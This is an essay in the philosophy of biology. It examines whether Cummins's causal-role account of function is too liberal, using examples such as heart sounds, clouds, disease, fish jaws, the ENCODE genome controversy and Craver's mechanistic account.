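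Cummins accepted that the heart could function as a noise-maker in a psychological explanation, so he did not mean to exclude noise-making as a function under every analysis. He thought that saying the heart functions as a noise-maker usually sounds wrong partly because nobody gives an analysis that uses the heart's noise.

Medical engineers now have a use for such an analysis. *Correlation of blood pressure and the ratio of S1 to S2* describes a system that picks up heart sounds with a stethoscope in the oesophagus. The ratio of the first sound to the second had a correlation of 0.914 with systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in each beat. To explain how such a monitor could track blood pressure, an engineer would have to cite the heart's capacity to make the two sounds. Most critics could accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker in this system, because the noise helps the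 monitor track blood pressure. They object to giving noise-making as a function of the ordinary heart, whose noise does nothing for the body.

If Cummins's conditions decide only what is worth saying, then every contribution to a capacity is still a function, and he has explained why we ignore most of them. The critics' conclusion would stand, though it might trouble us less. If the conditions decide what is true, he can deny the liberality objection's premise that every contribution is a function. But then the conditions must give the right results, and the cardiological explanation of heart sounds meets them. The conditions therefore don't exclude noise-making from the heart's functions on either reading.

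Cummins also admits that his measures have no cut-off point. As organisation becomes less important, he says, talk of functions makes less and less sense, and "there is no help for it". He concludes that the appropriateness of function statements is a matter of degree. This fits awkwardly with a yes-or-no definition of having a function, but it is not a serious fault. We can still recognise clear cases of baldness, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. A sliding scale would satisfy many critics if it put pumping near the top and noise-making near the bottom, but Cummins's does not, because the explanation of the heart's sounds includes so much of the explanation of its pumping.

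### Weight, clouds, disease and free choice

The conditions work best on Sober's example of the heart's weight, where one weight explains another and the only organisation is addition. No further research could make this analysis more interesting, since there is nothing more to find out about how the weights combine. Further research could make the analysis of heart noise more interesting, because (10) left out most of what there was to explain.

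Clouds get a middling score. The sun evaporates seawater, winds carry the vapour inland, the air cools until clouds form, and the clouds release rain. Each of these steps is simpler than keeping the soil moist all year, and their order matters. The organisation is looser than in an animal, where nerves and valves regulate the flow. But the complaint was that clouds are not for anything. A meteorologist could raise the score and make the analysis more interesting by adding ocean currents, mountain ranges and the water that forests return to the air, but the clouds would still have no purpose.

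Harmful capacities can score as high as healthy ones, since none of the measures depends on benefit. In myasthenia gravis, for example, many steps lead to paralysis, and none resembles it. Normally the aortic valve closes slightly before the pulmonary valve. When Shahmohammadi and colleagues used the heart-sound model to simulate severe failure of the left side of the heart, the left ventricle took longer to contract, the aortic valve closed late, and the two parts of the second sound could merge or change places. The model explains this sign of disease well, so by Cummins's definition the weakened muscle has the function of delaying the valve's closure.

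Cummins's appendix example, which he used against Hempel and Nagel, follows the same pattern as heart noise. His conditions exclude "The appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis" as trivial, because it explains a liability to inflammation by citing an organ that is liable to inflammation. They admit a pathologist's much better explanation, which describes how a blockage lets bacteria multiply, raises the pressure inside the appendix and cuts off its blood supply.

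The conditions provide some protection against target capacities chosen at will. An analysis of an animal's weight or a bell's ring will be uninteresting by Cummins's measures, whatever anyone's preferences. But many capacities of the same system have interesting analyses, and the measures do not require us to choose one of these over another. Matters would be worse if Cummins said that a part's real function is the one it has relative to the most interesting analysis. The model of the heart's sounds contains a model of the whole circulation and adds a further set of interacting parts, so the heart's noise would rank above its pumping on the measure of complexity.

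## Does scientific practice make the objection harmless?

Cummins's measures do not exclude the heart's noise, but that might not matter if scientists never assign functions to such effects. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder, who has studied the jaws of fish, defend him along these lines. They argue that anatomists already use the word "function" much as Cummins defines it, and they add no condition to his definition.

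### The same rules for both accounts

Their argument starts from how Millikan and Neander defend selected-effect functions. Earlier critics of those accounts relied on imaginary cases and ordinary speech. One critic might imagine a lion created by a miracle and insist that its heart would have a function even though the lion had no ancestors. Another might point out that William Harvey said the heart's function was to pump blood long before anyone knew of natural selection, so he could hardly have meant that selection favoured hearts for pumping.

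Millikan and Neander reply that they are not defining the ordinary word "function". Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. Gold had that atomic number in Harvey's day, although he knew of neither atomic numbers nor natural selection. Neander analyses what biologists mean by the word, and biologists do not have to describe lions that come into existence by miracle.

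Amundson and Lauder accept this defence and claim the same protection for Cummins. Their argument has four steps:

1. An account of a scientific concept has to fit the science, and need not fit ordinary speakers' sense of what sounds odd.
2. Millikan and Neander rely on this principle when they dismiss counterexamples to their own accounts.
3. Their examples against Cummins depend on how odd it sounds to say that clouds have the function of making rain, or that geological plates have functions.
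4. If the lion does not count against selected effects, these examples do not count against causal roles.

The third step is open to challenge because clouds, unlike miraculous lions, exist. A definition of gold can leave open whether imaginary metals would count, but it is wrong if it includes lead. Scientists study clouds, plates and diseased muscles. If Cummins's definition gives these things functions and scientists would not, it fails as an account of scientific usage, regardless of how it sounds to anyone else.

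Amundson and Lauder therefore need their claim that real scientists functionally analyse only organisms and artifacts, because any other analyses would be uninteresting by Cummins's measures. They ask, for instance, whether plate movements are any simpler than the earthquakes they would explain. The rocks may form complex structures, but an explanation of earthquakes does not need to appeal to much organisation.

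### Two fish jaws

Amundson and Lauder draw their positive case from anatomy. Suppose an anatomist wants to explain how a certain fish crushes things in its jaw. The jaw is the containing system, crushing is the target capacity, and one of the parts is a muscle that pulls two bones together when it contracts. They imagine two versions of this jaw.

In the first version, the muscle forces the two bones together, crushing whatever lies between them. The muscle's pull is hardly simpler than the jaw's crushing, or different in kind, and there is almost no organisation to describe. They rate this analysis as having very low value.

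The second jaw has many parts and crushes by a complicated rolling and grinding. The muscle is much too weak to do the crushing alone. It moves one bone into position to support one of the jaw's several directions of motion, and it must do this at a particular time in the crushing cycle, in coordination with other muscles. The muscle moves in only one dimension, whereas the jaw moves in three. This analysis has high value because it explains a complex capacity mostly by how simple capacities are organised.

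In both cases, the anatomist explains the jaw without mentioning what it is for. The fish may eat snails, and this may be why the anatomist chose to study its jaw, but the snails are not part of the analysis. If the fish were also found to make mating sounds with its jaws, the anatomist might test the muscle under new conditions, but would not revise the account of the muscle's function in crushing.

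The comparison shows how Cummins's measures apply to real research, but it also raises a problem for the reply about clouds. The muscle in the simple jaw surely has the function of pulling the bones together, and no biologist would deny this just because the arrangement is crude. An analysis can therefore have very low value and still identify a genuine function, so the low value of an analysis of clouds does not show that clouds lack one. Biologists also treat the simple jaw and the water cycle differently, even though the water cycle arguably has the more complex organisation.

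Amundson and Lauder give the snails too little attention. They say in their conclusion that studies of how animals live suggest which systems an anatomist should analyse. This knowledge is not part of the analysis, but it helps anatomists choose the target capacity, and that choice is the source of the liberality. Anatomists avoid pointless targets at least partly because they know what animals do with their parts.

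### A wider usage than Cummins's

Some anatomists are more liberal than Cummins. Amundson and Lauder take their account of anatomical vocabulary from a 1965 article by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who treat form and function as two measurable aspects of any bone, muscle or ligament. A part's form is its shape and material. Its function includes all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form and can be described without mentioning the animal's environment. What the animal does with the part in its environment is the part's biological role. Saying that selection shaped the part for that role requires a further inference, because anatomists cannot measure this directly.

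On this usage, functions include capacities that a part never exercises. Bock and von Wahlert suggest that an anatomist might study a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length, even if it never shortens by more than 10 per cent during the animal's life. Cummins would not count the muscle's behaviour at that length as a function unless it helped explain something the whole animal or one of its systems can do. Bock was interested in unused capacities because they sometimes acquire new uses in evolution. Other anatomists, including Lauder, mostly study how animals actually use their parts.

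Bock and von Wahlert's usage supports the claim that a science can talk about functions without implying purpose. However, it also makes noise-making a function of the heart without any need for an analysis, since the capacity to vibrate is a physical property that arises from the heart's form. Anatomists who speak this way can still draw the distinction that critics accuse Cummins of losing, between what an animal uses a part for and what the part merely does, but they use the term "biological role" to draw it.

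Amundson and Lauder use the same vocabulary to argue that selected effects could not replace causal roles. According to Bock and von Wahlert, the muscles and bones of a jaw usually share its biological role, chewing food. Each contributes something different to the chewing, and a theory that recognised only the shared role could not describe these contributions. A defender of selected effects can answer that selection favoured each muscle for its own movement.

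That answer is hard to verify, even for much-studied parts. In 1985 Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of early insect wings and found that short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped an insect raise its body temperature. Selection may therefore have favoured wings first for warmth and only later, when they had grown large enough, for flight. Selection for one trait also tends to change others. Lizards selected for running endurance might have larger hearts and lay more eggs, although selection favoured neither change. An anatomist can measure what a muscle does today without solving such problems. This is a good reason for anatomists not to adopt selected-effect functions as their remedy for liberality.

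### Identifying a heart without its function

This independence would be an illusion if anatomists needed selected effects to identify the parts they analyse, as Neander argues they do. Hearts differ greatly in shape between species and some are malformed, so in her view only their function, meaning the effect they were selected for, can define them.

Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists identify most parts by homology. Parts in different species are homologous if they derive from the same part in a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous as forelimbs despite their different uses. The wings of a bird and a butterfly have the same use but are not homologous. Anatomists sometimes have two words for the same part. "Kneecap" describes what a bone does, while "patella" names the bone itself, which in some species is too small to cap the knee.

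Anatomists identify homologies from the same structural and embryonic evidence that lets them recognise a malformed heart, and they did so before Darwin. If they had identified parts by function, they would have missed some of the best evidence for his theory. For example, two of the bones in a mammal's ear are homologous to the bones of a reptile's jaw hinge, and these are homologous to parts of the arches that support a fish's gills.

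Amundson and Lauder concede that "heart" is a functional term when it covers both vertebrates and molluscs, whose hearts are not homologous. But all vertebrate hearts are homologous. An anatomist can recognise a mammal's heart muscle under a microscope by the discs that connect its cells electrically. So one can say what a vertebrate heart is without mentioning its selected effects or its causal role.

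Griffiths agrees with them in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, arguing that biologists must describe a part's structure and causal role, and classify it by homology, before they can say anything coherent about what selection favoured it for.

Rosenberg and Neander (2009), in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, reply that homology alone cannot identify the parts that biologists compare. Homology is sameness due to common descent. Common descent explains the sameness, but the sameness must consist in something more, or Darwin's theory would imply that every kind of organ is the same as every other. Biologists therefore need to describe the parts before they can compare them, and Rosenberg and Neander argue that this description often includes selected effects.

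Rosenberg and Neander's main example is the ear bones. The adult ear bones, jaw hinge and gill arches lie in different places and look quite different, and the gill arches of early fish were cartilage, not bone. Biologists connect them through a chain of intermediate forms, including *Morganucodon*, a small early mammal whose jaw hinge also served for hearing. Rosenberg and Neander argue that biologists accept the chain partly because they can see how selection might have turned a gill support into a jaw hinge and then into an ear bone. Embryos also provide evidence, but using it requires saying what makes two embryonic structures the same.

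They add that homology by itself does not distinguish a wing from an arm, since a robin's wing and a human arm are homologous as forelimbs. They say biologists distinguish the two by looking at what selection favoured each limb for. This also allows for abnormal parts. A sparrow's broken wing is still homologous, as a wing, to a robin's wing, although it no longer helps the sparrow fly.

Rosenberg and Neander make a good case about words such as "wing". They are less convincing when they claim that even calling something a bone, rather than a lump of calcium carbonate, presupposes a hypothesis about adaptation. Bone has a distinctive microscopic structure, and an anatomist can recognise it without any view about why it evolved. They also call themselves pluralists and accept that structure alone defines some homologies. This leaves plenty of parts that anatomists can identify and analyse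 in the way Amundson and Lauder describe.

The dispute does little to settle the liberality objection. If anatomists can identify a heart without knowing what it is for, they still need a reason to call pumping, rather than thumping, its function. If they rely on selected effects to identify it, the heart still thumps as well as pumps, and Cummins's definition applies to both effects.

### What keeps scientists away from clouds?

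Amundson and Lauder explain the lack of interest in clouds with Millikan's remark that, in the actual world, only things with proper functions have interesting causal-role functions. They say that rainfall and earthquakes have no history of selection "and so no complex functional organization".

If this explanation is right, the real restriction may be selection rather than scientific practice. If causal-role analysis gives sensible results because all the interesting systems were produced by selection, or by creatures that selection produced, then the history of selection distinguishes the heart from the cloud. Amundson and Lauder can consistently reply that selection explains only why complex systems exist and is not part of what their functions are. But then causal roles and selected effects agree only contingently, and evidence could show that they do not.

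Geology provides some evidence against Amundson and Lauder's claim that this kind of analysis is confined to organisms and artifacts. They chose earthquakes as the target capacity, but tectonic plates also help explain how the earth's temperature stays within limits over millions of years. Rain dissolves rock and, in the process, removes carbon dioxide from the air. Rivers carry the carbon to the sea, where it settles in sediment. Moving plates drag some of the sediment down into the hot interior, and volcanoes return the carbon to the air. Rock dissolves faster in a warm, wet climate, so the cycle tends to correct changes in temperature. Each step is simpler than the regulation of a planet's climate and unlike it, and the explanation depends on how the steps are connected. Living things speed up parts of the cycle, but the cycle itself has no history of selection. Earth scientists may prefer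 to speak of the plates' "role", but they still carry out this kind of analysis.

Even if Millikan's remark were true of whole systems, it would not exclude unwanted effects of their parts. Amundson and Lauder themselves observe, in another context, that a complex item may have a history of selection even though selection did not favour every causal property of every component. They need this point to keep causal-role functions distinct from selected-effect functions. But it also means that a heart can have a history of selection and an interesting organisation, and still make a noise that selection never favoured. The only whimsical examples they answer are clouds, plates and the heart's weight. They could not answer heart noise or disease by a similar appeal to practice, because engineers have modelled heart sounds in detail and medical researchers spend their careers analysing how diseases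 work.

Neander also thinks that selection guides physiologists' practice without their mentioning it. As Garson reports her argument in *How to be a function pluralist*, no two bodies are exactly alike and physiologists cannot analyse each one separately, so they describe a system in which every part functions normally. Neander argues that selected effects are the best way to make sense of "normally". If she is right, selection helps to explain why textbooks describe healthy hearts, but not why they would omit heart sounds, since healthy hearts make them.

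Garson classes Amundson and Lauder among philosophers who assign different senses of "function" to different branches of biology. They say, for example, that the selected-effect sense is common in the study of animal behaviour and that anatomy needs the causal-role sense. This arrangement can prevent confusion only if readers know which sense biologists in a given field are using. Genome research draws on biochemistry, medicine and evolutionary biology, and it led to a public dispute in 2012 over which sense was meant.

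### The claim about 80 per cent of the genome

The human genome contains about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. For decades many biologists had thought most of it was "junk" that did nothing for the organism. The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large project, began in 2003 to map all the functional elements. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012) announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the genome.

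The consortium defined a functional element as a discrete segment of the genome that encodes a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or that shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as binding to a protein. It analysed 1,640 data sets, including experiments on 147 cell types. It found that 80.4 per cent of the genome takes part in at least one biochemical event involving RNA or chromatin (DNA packaged with proteins) in at least one cell type. Because one event in one cell type is enough to count, testing more cells or more kinds of event can raise the total but never lower it.

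Evolutionary evidence gives a much smaller figure. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, a process called purifying selection, so the sequences where they occur change less over time than they otherwise would. The consortium itself cited estimates that 3 to 8 per cent of bases are under purifying selection, although it mentioned that some analyses had suggested much more. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent. A third approach looks for DNA that would change the organism if altered. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* uses this definition of function, combines 22 kinds of data to predict which bases meet it, and arrives at 33.3 per cent.

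| What counts | Share of the human genome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coding for protein | 1.22% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Being subject to purifying selection | 3–15% | *Mutational Load* |
| Lying in a region bound by one of the DNA-binding proteins tested | 8.1% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Being likely to affect the organism if altered | 33.3% | *A Statistical Framework* |
| Appearing in long RNA molecules or known gene segments | 62% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
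| Taking part in any of the biochemical events measured, in any cell type tested | 80.4% | ENCODE Project Consortium |

Some of the spread comes from the limits of each method, but much of it arises because the methods measure different things. The critics mostly objected to the word "function", not to the data. Discover's *ENCODE* quotes the biologist T. Ryan Gregory, who thought the discussion of junk DNA was less sophisticated than the literature from decades earlier, but called the project's results the most detailed overview of genome elements so far.

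Dan Graur and his colleagues, and separately W. Ford Doolittle, attacked the 80 per cent claim in 2013. According to Garson, they argued that ENCODE understood "function" far more liberally than biologists normally do. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* illustrates the complaint with a car hitting a pedestrian. If every activity is a function, the hood has the function of harming the pedestrian, and the pedestrian has the function of denting the hood.

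*On causal roles and selected effects* identifies two mistakes. The first is logical. ENCODE looked for activities shared by known functional genes, but even if every functional gene has a certain activity, it does not follow that everything with that activity is functional. Because cells are noisy, some DNA will bind proteins or produce RNA by accident. The second mistake is to assume that causing something is enough to make it a function. Certain repeated DNA sequences contribute to Huntington's disease, but causing the disease is not their function.

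In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) say that defenders of causal-role functions tended to rely on biologists' common sense, and that ENCODE shows this confidence "to have been misplaced". They also suspect that researchers often assume a selected effect when deciding which causal roles to study, especially when the role is complex. They warn against that assumption with the example of the heart's noise, which is complex and rhythmic.

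Doolittle and colleagues observe that many biologists would accept that a gene "functions in" the progression of a disease, but most would refuse to say that the gene's function is to contribute to the disease. This difference in wording supports Millikan's distinction between functioning as something and having it as a purpose. It also shows that scientists assign causal roles in harmful processes, and that careful wording keeps those roles separate from purposes. Doolittle and colleagues would reserve "function" for selected effects and use "effect", "activity" or "role" for everything else.

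### Did ENCODE apply Cummins's definition?

A defender of Cummins can reply that the consortium did not use his definition. Its criterion requires only an event that a laboratory can detect, with no reference to a containing system or a target capacity. If a protein binds to a stretch of DNA and nothing else in the cell depends on the binding, the binding explains nothing of interest about the cell. On this reading, the 80 per cent figure counts activities, many of which may not be causal-role functions.

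This reply has limited force. Someone could supply the missing target capacity by asking how a cell produces its particular mixture of RNA. Every stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA contributes to that mixture, and the copying machinery is intricate enough to satisfy Cummins's measures. Most of the genome might then have a causal-role function after all, including the parts that the cell copies by accident. The reply also does not support Amundson and Lauder's claim about practice. If the working scientists in the consortium used "function" even more loosely than Cummins allows, scientific practice did not prevent the misuse.

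Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) replied on ENCODE's behalf in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. They say there is no universal definition of function and that different sciences rely on different evidence. Geneticists alter DNA and look for a change in the organism, evolutionary biologists look for sequences that selection has preserved, and biochemists look for molecular activity. Each method has limitations. For example, deleting a sequence may have no visible effect because another sequence does the same job, and comparisons between species can hardly detect elements that only humans have.

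They also concede much of what the critics wanted, writing that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". For example, binding by the protein GATA1 is essential at some of the DNA sites that control genes in developing red blood cells, but GATA1 also binds at many sites where researchers have found no sign of function.

Garson reads their reply as endorsing pluralism, the view that causal roles and selected effects both have a place in molecular biology. But Kellis and colleagues mainly distinguish kinds of evidence rather than kinds of function. If the three methods all provide evidence for one property, we need to know what that property is. If they detect different properties, there is no single functional share of the genome to estimate. Doolittle and colleagues make a similar complaint in a note added just before publication, saying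 that the ENCODE scientists discuss methods and avoid the problem of what "function" means.

### Where the dispute stands

Biologists have not settled on one meaning of "function" since then. *Genomic indicators of gene function* still contrasts ENCODE's reliance on biochemical activity with the selected-effect view, and treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers have to demonstrate function rather than assume it. Other researchers combine the search for conserved sequences with the search for biochemical activity. *Genetic effects of sequence-conserved enhancer-like elements on human complex traits* describes the two as complementary ways to find functional DNA.

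Some geneticists now say which sense of "function" they intend. *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information* concerns DNA that helps a cell to splice RNA, which means cutting out some segments and joining the rest. It cites Cummins, and Amundson and Lauder, for the causal-role sense, but counts an element as functional only if disrupting it lowers fitness enough for selection to act. If any effect on the organism were enough, every site where a mutation disrupts splicing would count. The distinction matters here because the researchers' test detects disrupted splicing but not lost fitness, which limits what they can conclude about function.

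The looser message persists in parts of medicine. *Next-Generation Sequencing*, a review of sequencing methods, discusses ENCODE under a heading about debunking the "myth" of junk DNA. *Current advances of epigenetics in periodontology from ENCODE project*, a review for gum disease researchers, states that scientists had mischaracterised more than 80 per cent of the genome as junk. Neither claim follows from the fact that most DNA takes part in some biochemical event.

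ENCODE's language has become more careful. *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes the project's biochemical marks as sites of "candidate" regulatory elements that "may serve functional roles". *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, which reports a later phase of the project, no longer accepts any reproducible signature. Apart from segments that specify a molecular product, it requires biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This definition is much closer to Cummins's account because it names a capacity, regulation, to which the activity must contribute. The change suggests that scientists can correct their usage, but in this case they did so by adopting a stricter definition. How much that definition excludes depends on what counts as a mechanistic role.

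## What does Craver's demand for mechanistic organisation add?

Carl Craver worked out an account of mechanistic roles in 2001, well before the ENCODE dispute. He keeps Cummins's definition but thinks it relies on the idea of an organised system, which Cummins never explained. He regards Cummins's three measures as only symptoms of a good analysis and wants to know what explains them. He proposes that the containing system should be a mechanism. Stating a part's function then means describing how the part fits into the mechanism's organisation and so contributes to what the mechanism does.

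A year earlier, Craver, Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden had defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. In the circulatory system, the entities include the heart, kidneys and valves, and the activities include pumping, filtering and directing the flow. Cummins was content with a flow chart, which can leave open what sort of thing carries out each step. Craver accepts flow charts as rough drafts, but a chart with only a word or two in each box doesn't show how anything in the actual system fills the role. He thinks a statement about function is only as precise as the account of organisation behind it.

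### When is a whole just the sum of its parts?

Craver explains organisation by first describing wholes that lack it. The philosopher William Wimsatt had set out four tests for whether a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of the whole that passes all four is an aggregate property. Craver applies the tests to the volume of a glass of neat gin and to the circulatory system's delivery of oxygen and calories.

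| Wimsatt's test for an aggregate | Volume of the gin | Delivery by the circulatory system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property stay the same if we rearrange the parts or swap them? | Yes. Stirring makes no difference. | No. A kidney cannot pump and a heart cannot filter. |
| If we add or remove parts, does only the amount change? | Yes. A sip leaves less gin, but still a volume of gin. | No. Without the heart, delivery stops altogether. |
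| Does the property survive taking the whole apart and putting it back together? | Yes. We can divide the gin among several glasses and pour it back. | Rarely. A surgeon has to reconnect every vessel correctly. |
| Are the parts free of interactions that affect the property? | Yes. No spoonful helps or hinders another in taking up room. | No. The parts speed up, slow down and redirect one another's work. |

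The tests apply to properties, so the same thing can be an aggregate in one respect and a mechanism in another. In *Levels* (2015), Craver imagines someone reshaping the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama without losing any cells. Its mass would stay the same, but it could no longer process information.

An animal's weight passes all four of Wimsatt's tests, at least for practical purposes, so there is no mechanism for the weight. On Craver's account, adding to it is therefore not a function of the heart. Cummins's measures gave the same result for this example, but Wimsatt's tests better explain why.

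Wimsatt's tests also give a better result than Cummins's measures for Amundson and Lauder's simple fish jaw. The analysis scored very low on those measures, although the muscle plainly has a function. By Wimsatt's tests the jaw is a mechanism, if a crude one, because swapping the muscle for one of the bones, or removing it, would do more than slightly weaken the bite.

However, few properties pass all four tests. Even the mass of a pile of sand depends very slightly on how the grains lie, according to relativity. Craver therefore describes a spectrum from aggregates to mechanisms. The flow of ions (charged atoms) through a cell's membrane is near the aggregate end, while the development of the brain cells that help an animal track its position requires precise organisation. If a function requires only some departure from a pure sum, nearly every effect will qualify. A stricter requirement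 would force someone to decide how much departure is enough, and Craver's account has no sharper cut-off than Cummins's.

### Place and timing

Mechanisms have what Craver calls active organisation: their parts act on one another in ways that depend on how they are arranged in space and time. The heart, for example, lies between the veins that bring blood to it and the arteries that take blood away. Its size suits theirs, and its shape allows it to work like a bellows. The blood passes through the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body, and each stage has a typical rate and duration. If the same parts were in a different order, the system would fail or become a different mechanism.

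The way a mechanism is organised provides evidence about its parts' functions, because a part cannot play a role in the mechanism if it is in the wrong place, acts too late or has no contact with the other parts. Researchers also remove parts, move them and substitute one for another, in effect carrying out Wimsatt's tests as experiments. William Harvey relied on both kinds of evidence when he argued in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood.

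A researcher can use such evidence to reject a mistaken claim about what a part does in a given mechanism. But the claims that cause problems for Cummins's account are mostly accurate. For example, the heart does make a noise, at a definite place and time.

### Three descriptions of one activity

Mechanisms also have a hierarchical organisation, because their parts are often mechanisms themselves. The circulatory system works partly because the heart pumps, and the heart pumps because its muscle fibres contract together. Davies makes such a hierarchy a condition for having functions at all, whereas Craver mainly uses it to distinguish three ways of describing a single activity. He lists four things that we might say the heart does:

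1. It distributes oxygen and calories to the body.
2. It pumps blood through the circulatory system.
3. It expels blood.
4. It contracts.

The first three are contextual descriptions, which mention things outside the heart. A heart cannot expel blood if there is no blood, and expelling blood will not circulate it unless the vessels form a circuit. Even a heart that circulates blood cannot distribute oxygen if the blood contains none. Each description in the list therefore covers less of the heart's surroundings than the one before. "It contracts" is an isolated description, since a heart can contract on its own, at least for a while. A constitutive description explains the contraction by the organised activity of the heart's muscle fibres.

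Craver uses these distinctions to point out an ambiguity in Cummins's account. Cummins says that ascribing a function to a part means ascribing a capacity that an analysis singles out by its role. The heart's function could then be the capacity itself, such as contracting, or the role, such as moving blood around the body. Someone can know one without the other, as when they know that spark plugs make sparks but not what the sparks do in an engine. Craver thinks a complete account of a part's function should give both.

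Craver also thinks that a contextual description explains something about the part. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had distinguished explaining an event by giving its causal history, as when we blame a man's heart disease on smoking and diet, from explaining it by describing the mechanism inside it. Craver adds that we can explain a part or an activity by "showing what it is for", which he takes to mean showing how it fits into a larger mechanism. This does not revive the idea, which Cummins attacked, that a part's effects explain why it is there. Craver denies that later stages of a mechanism produce earlier ones, except through ordinary feedback. His use of "for" is much weaker than Millikan's, which depends on a thing's ancestors. For Craver, a thing is for whatever it contributes to a mechanism we want to understand.

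An isolated description must also include the places where the part interacts with its surroundings, which Craver calls interfaces. The heart, for example, exchanges blood with the vessels, gives off heat and makes what he calls "glub-blub noises". Only some interfaces matter to any one mechanism. For circulation, the relevant ones are those with the blood and the vessels, so the description of the heart's role leaves out the noise. Cummins's definition already gives this result. Craver's version would add something if it included a way to decide which effects are relevant.

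### A test for belonging to a mechanism

Craver proposed such a test, which he called mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote its most explicit statement in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A part's activity is relevant to what the whole does if we can change each by changing the other. It is irrelevant if we can change neither by changing the other.

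The heart's pumping passes both halves of the test. If a drug slows the heart enough, less oxygen reaches the tissues. If the person starts to run, the body delivers more oxygen and the heart beats faster. The heart's noise passes only one half. Running makes the first heart sound louder, so a change in the whole changes the noise. But if a doctor could damp the vibrations without altering the flow of blood, the tissues would get just as much oxygen as before.

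The heart's noise passes one half of Craver's test and fails the other, so his statement, read strictly, does not cover it. But he clearly means to exclude such effects, which he calls "sterile effects". For example, blood flow in the brain changes when people perform mental tasks. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Craver denies that these changes belong to the mechanism that performs the task, on the grounds that changing a part should change the whole. The same requirement excludes the heart's noise from the mechanism of circulation.

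The other half of the test has caused more trouble. Craver requires the changes to be ideal interventions, a notion he takes from James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing may affect another only by way of the first. But a whole consists of its parts, so whatever changes the whole must change some of its parts directly. When someone runs, for instance, the faster heartbeat is part of the increase in circulation, not an effect of it. Baumgartner and Casini explain that nobody can therefore carry out an ideal intervention on the whole. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also reports that Woodward's requirements make mutual manipulability impossible.

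Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), offer a replacement. They treat what the whole does as a process with an input and an output, and say that a part's activity belongs to the mechanism if it comes causally between the two. Three experiments, taken together, are enough to establish this:

- Start the process while blocking the part's activity, and find that the output changes or fails to occur.
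- Stimulate the part's activity, and find that the output occurs.
- Start the process normally, and find that the part becomes active.

The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and in roughly the same range, in all three.

In circulation, the input might be a muscle's increased demand for oxygen and the output the arrival of more oxygen. The heart's faster pumping comes between them, but the heart's noise does not, because nothing later in the process depends on it. This seems the right way to exclude the noise from the mechanism.

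But the experiments cannot show that a part does not belong. Craver and colleagues offer them only as sufficient evidence that it does, because some components fail them. If we remove one of a person's kidneys, the other makes up for the loss, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would see no change. Cummins used the same fact against Nagel. The part of a bicycle's frame that holds the pedal axle also fails, since nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the new test gives no basis for separating components from other parts. They also think it is unclear what "causally between" means, and find that none of three readings fits the experiments.

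The lack of a test for exclusion is a serious gap if we want to answer the liberality objection, because that objection concerns effects that we should exclude. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) makes another criticism, arguing that the new account turns the relation between a mechanism and its components into ordinary causation along a path from input to output. That is a problem for anyone who wanted a special, non-causal relation between wholes and parts, but it matters less here because a causal-role function needs only a causal contribution.

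### Explaining a neuron by its quarters

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more broadly, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, that the mechanists have not said what separates a good mechanistic explanation from a bad one. The paper's example is a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, the incoming chemicals open channels in the cell's membrane and charged atoms rush in. The resulting change in voltage spreads along the cell to the far end, where it causes small sacs to release their contents.

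She then constructs three bad explanations of the same behaviour. Each describes organised parts that change in regular ways and connects the input to the output:

- The first replaces the opening of the channels with a slight vibration of the membrane, which we are to suppose always accompanies the arrival of the chemicals but has no further effects.
- The next divides the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
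- The last describes every atom in the cell.

The membrane's vibration is much like the heart's noise, since both are side effects of a process that would go on without them. Craver can exclude the vibration by using Woodward's theory, on which a cause is something we could in principle use to change its effect. Franklin-Hall calls this perfectly reasonable, but she points out that the exclusion then depends on a theory of causation that has nothing in particular to do with mechanisms. Her point applies equally to the heart. We can exclude the noise from the explanation of circulation because it makes no difference to the delivery of oxygen, whether or not we call the circulatory system a mechanism.

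The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver requires that scientists be able to detect a genuine component in several ways and use it to change other things. It must also exist under normal conditions and have stable properties. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron meets all these conditions, at least on any reading the mechanists could accept. It also passes the original test of mutual manipulability. Changing what reaches one quarter can change what the neuron releases, and exposing the whole neuron to the chemicals changes what each quarter does. She objects that simply insisting on the parts scientists accept would only report what scientists do, without explaining why.

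Craver recognises the problem in *Levels*, where he imagines dividing his dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. He answers that biologists look for parts that are more or less separable from their surroundings, an idea he takes from Herbert Simon. Interactions within such parts are stronger than interactions between them. This criterion may well exclude the quarter-neurons, because the cell's membrane is no less connected across each cut than on either side of it.

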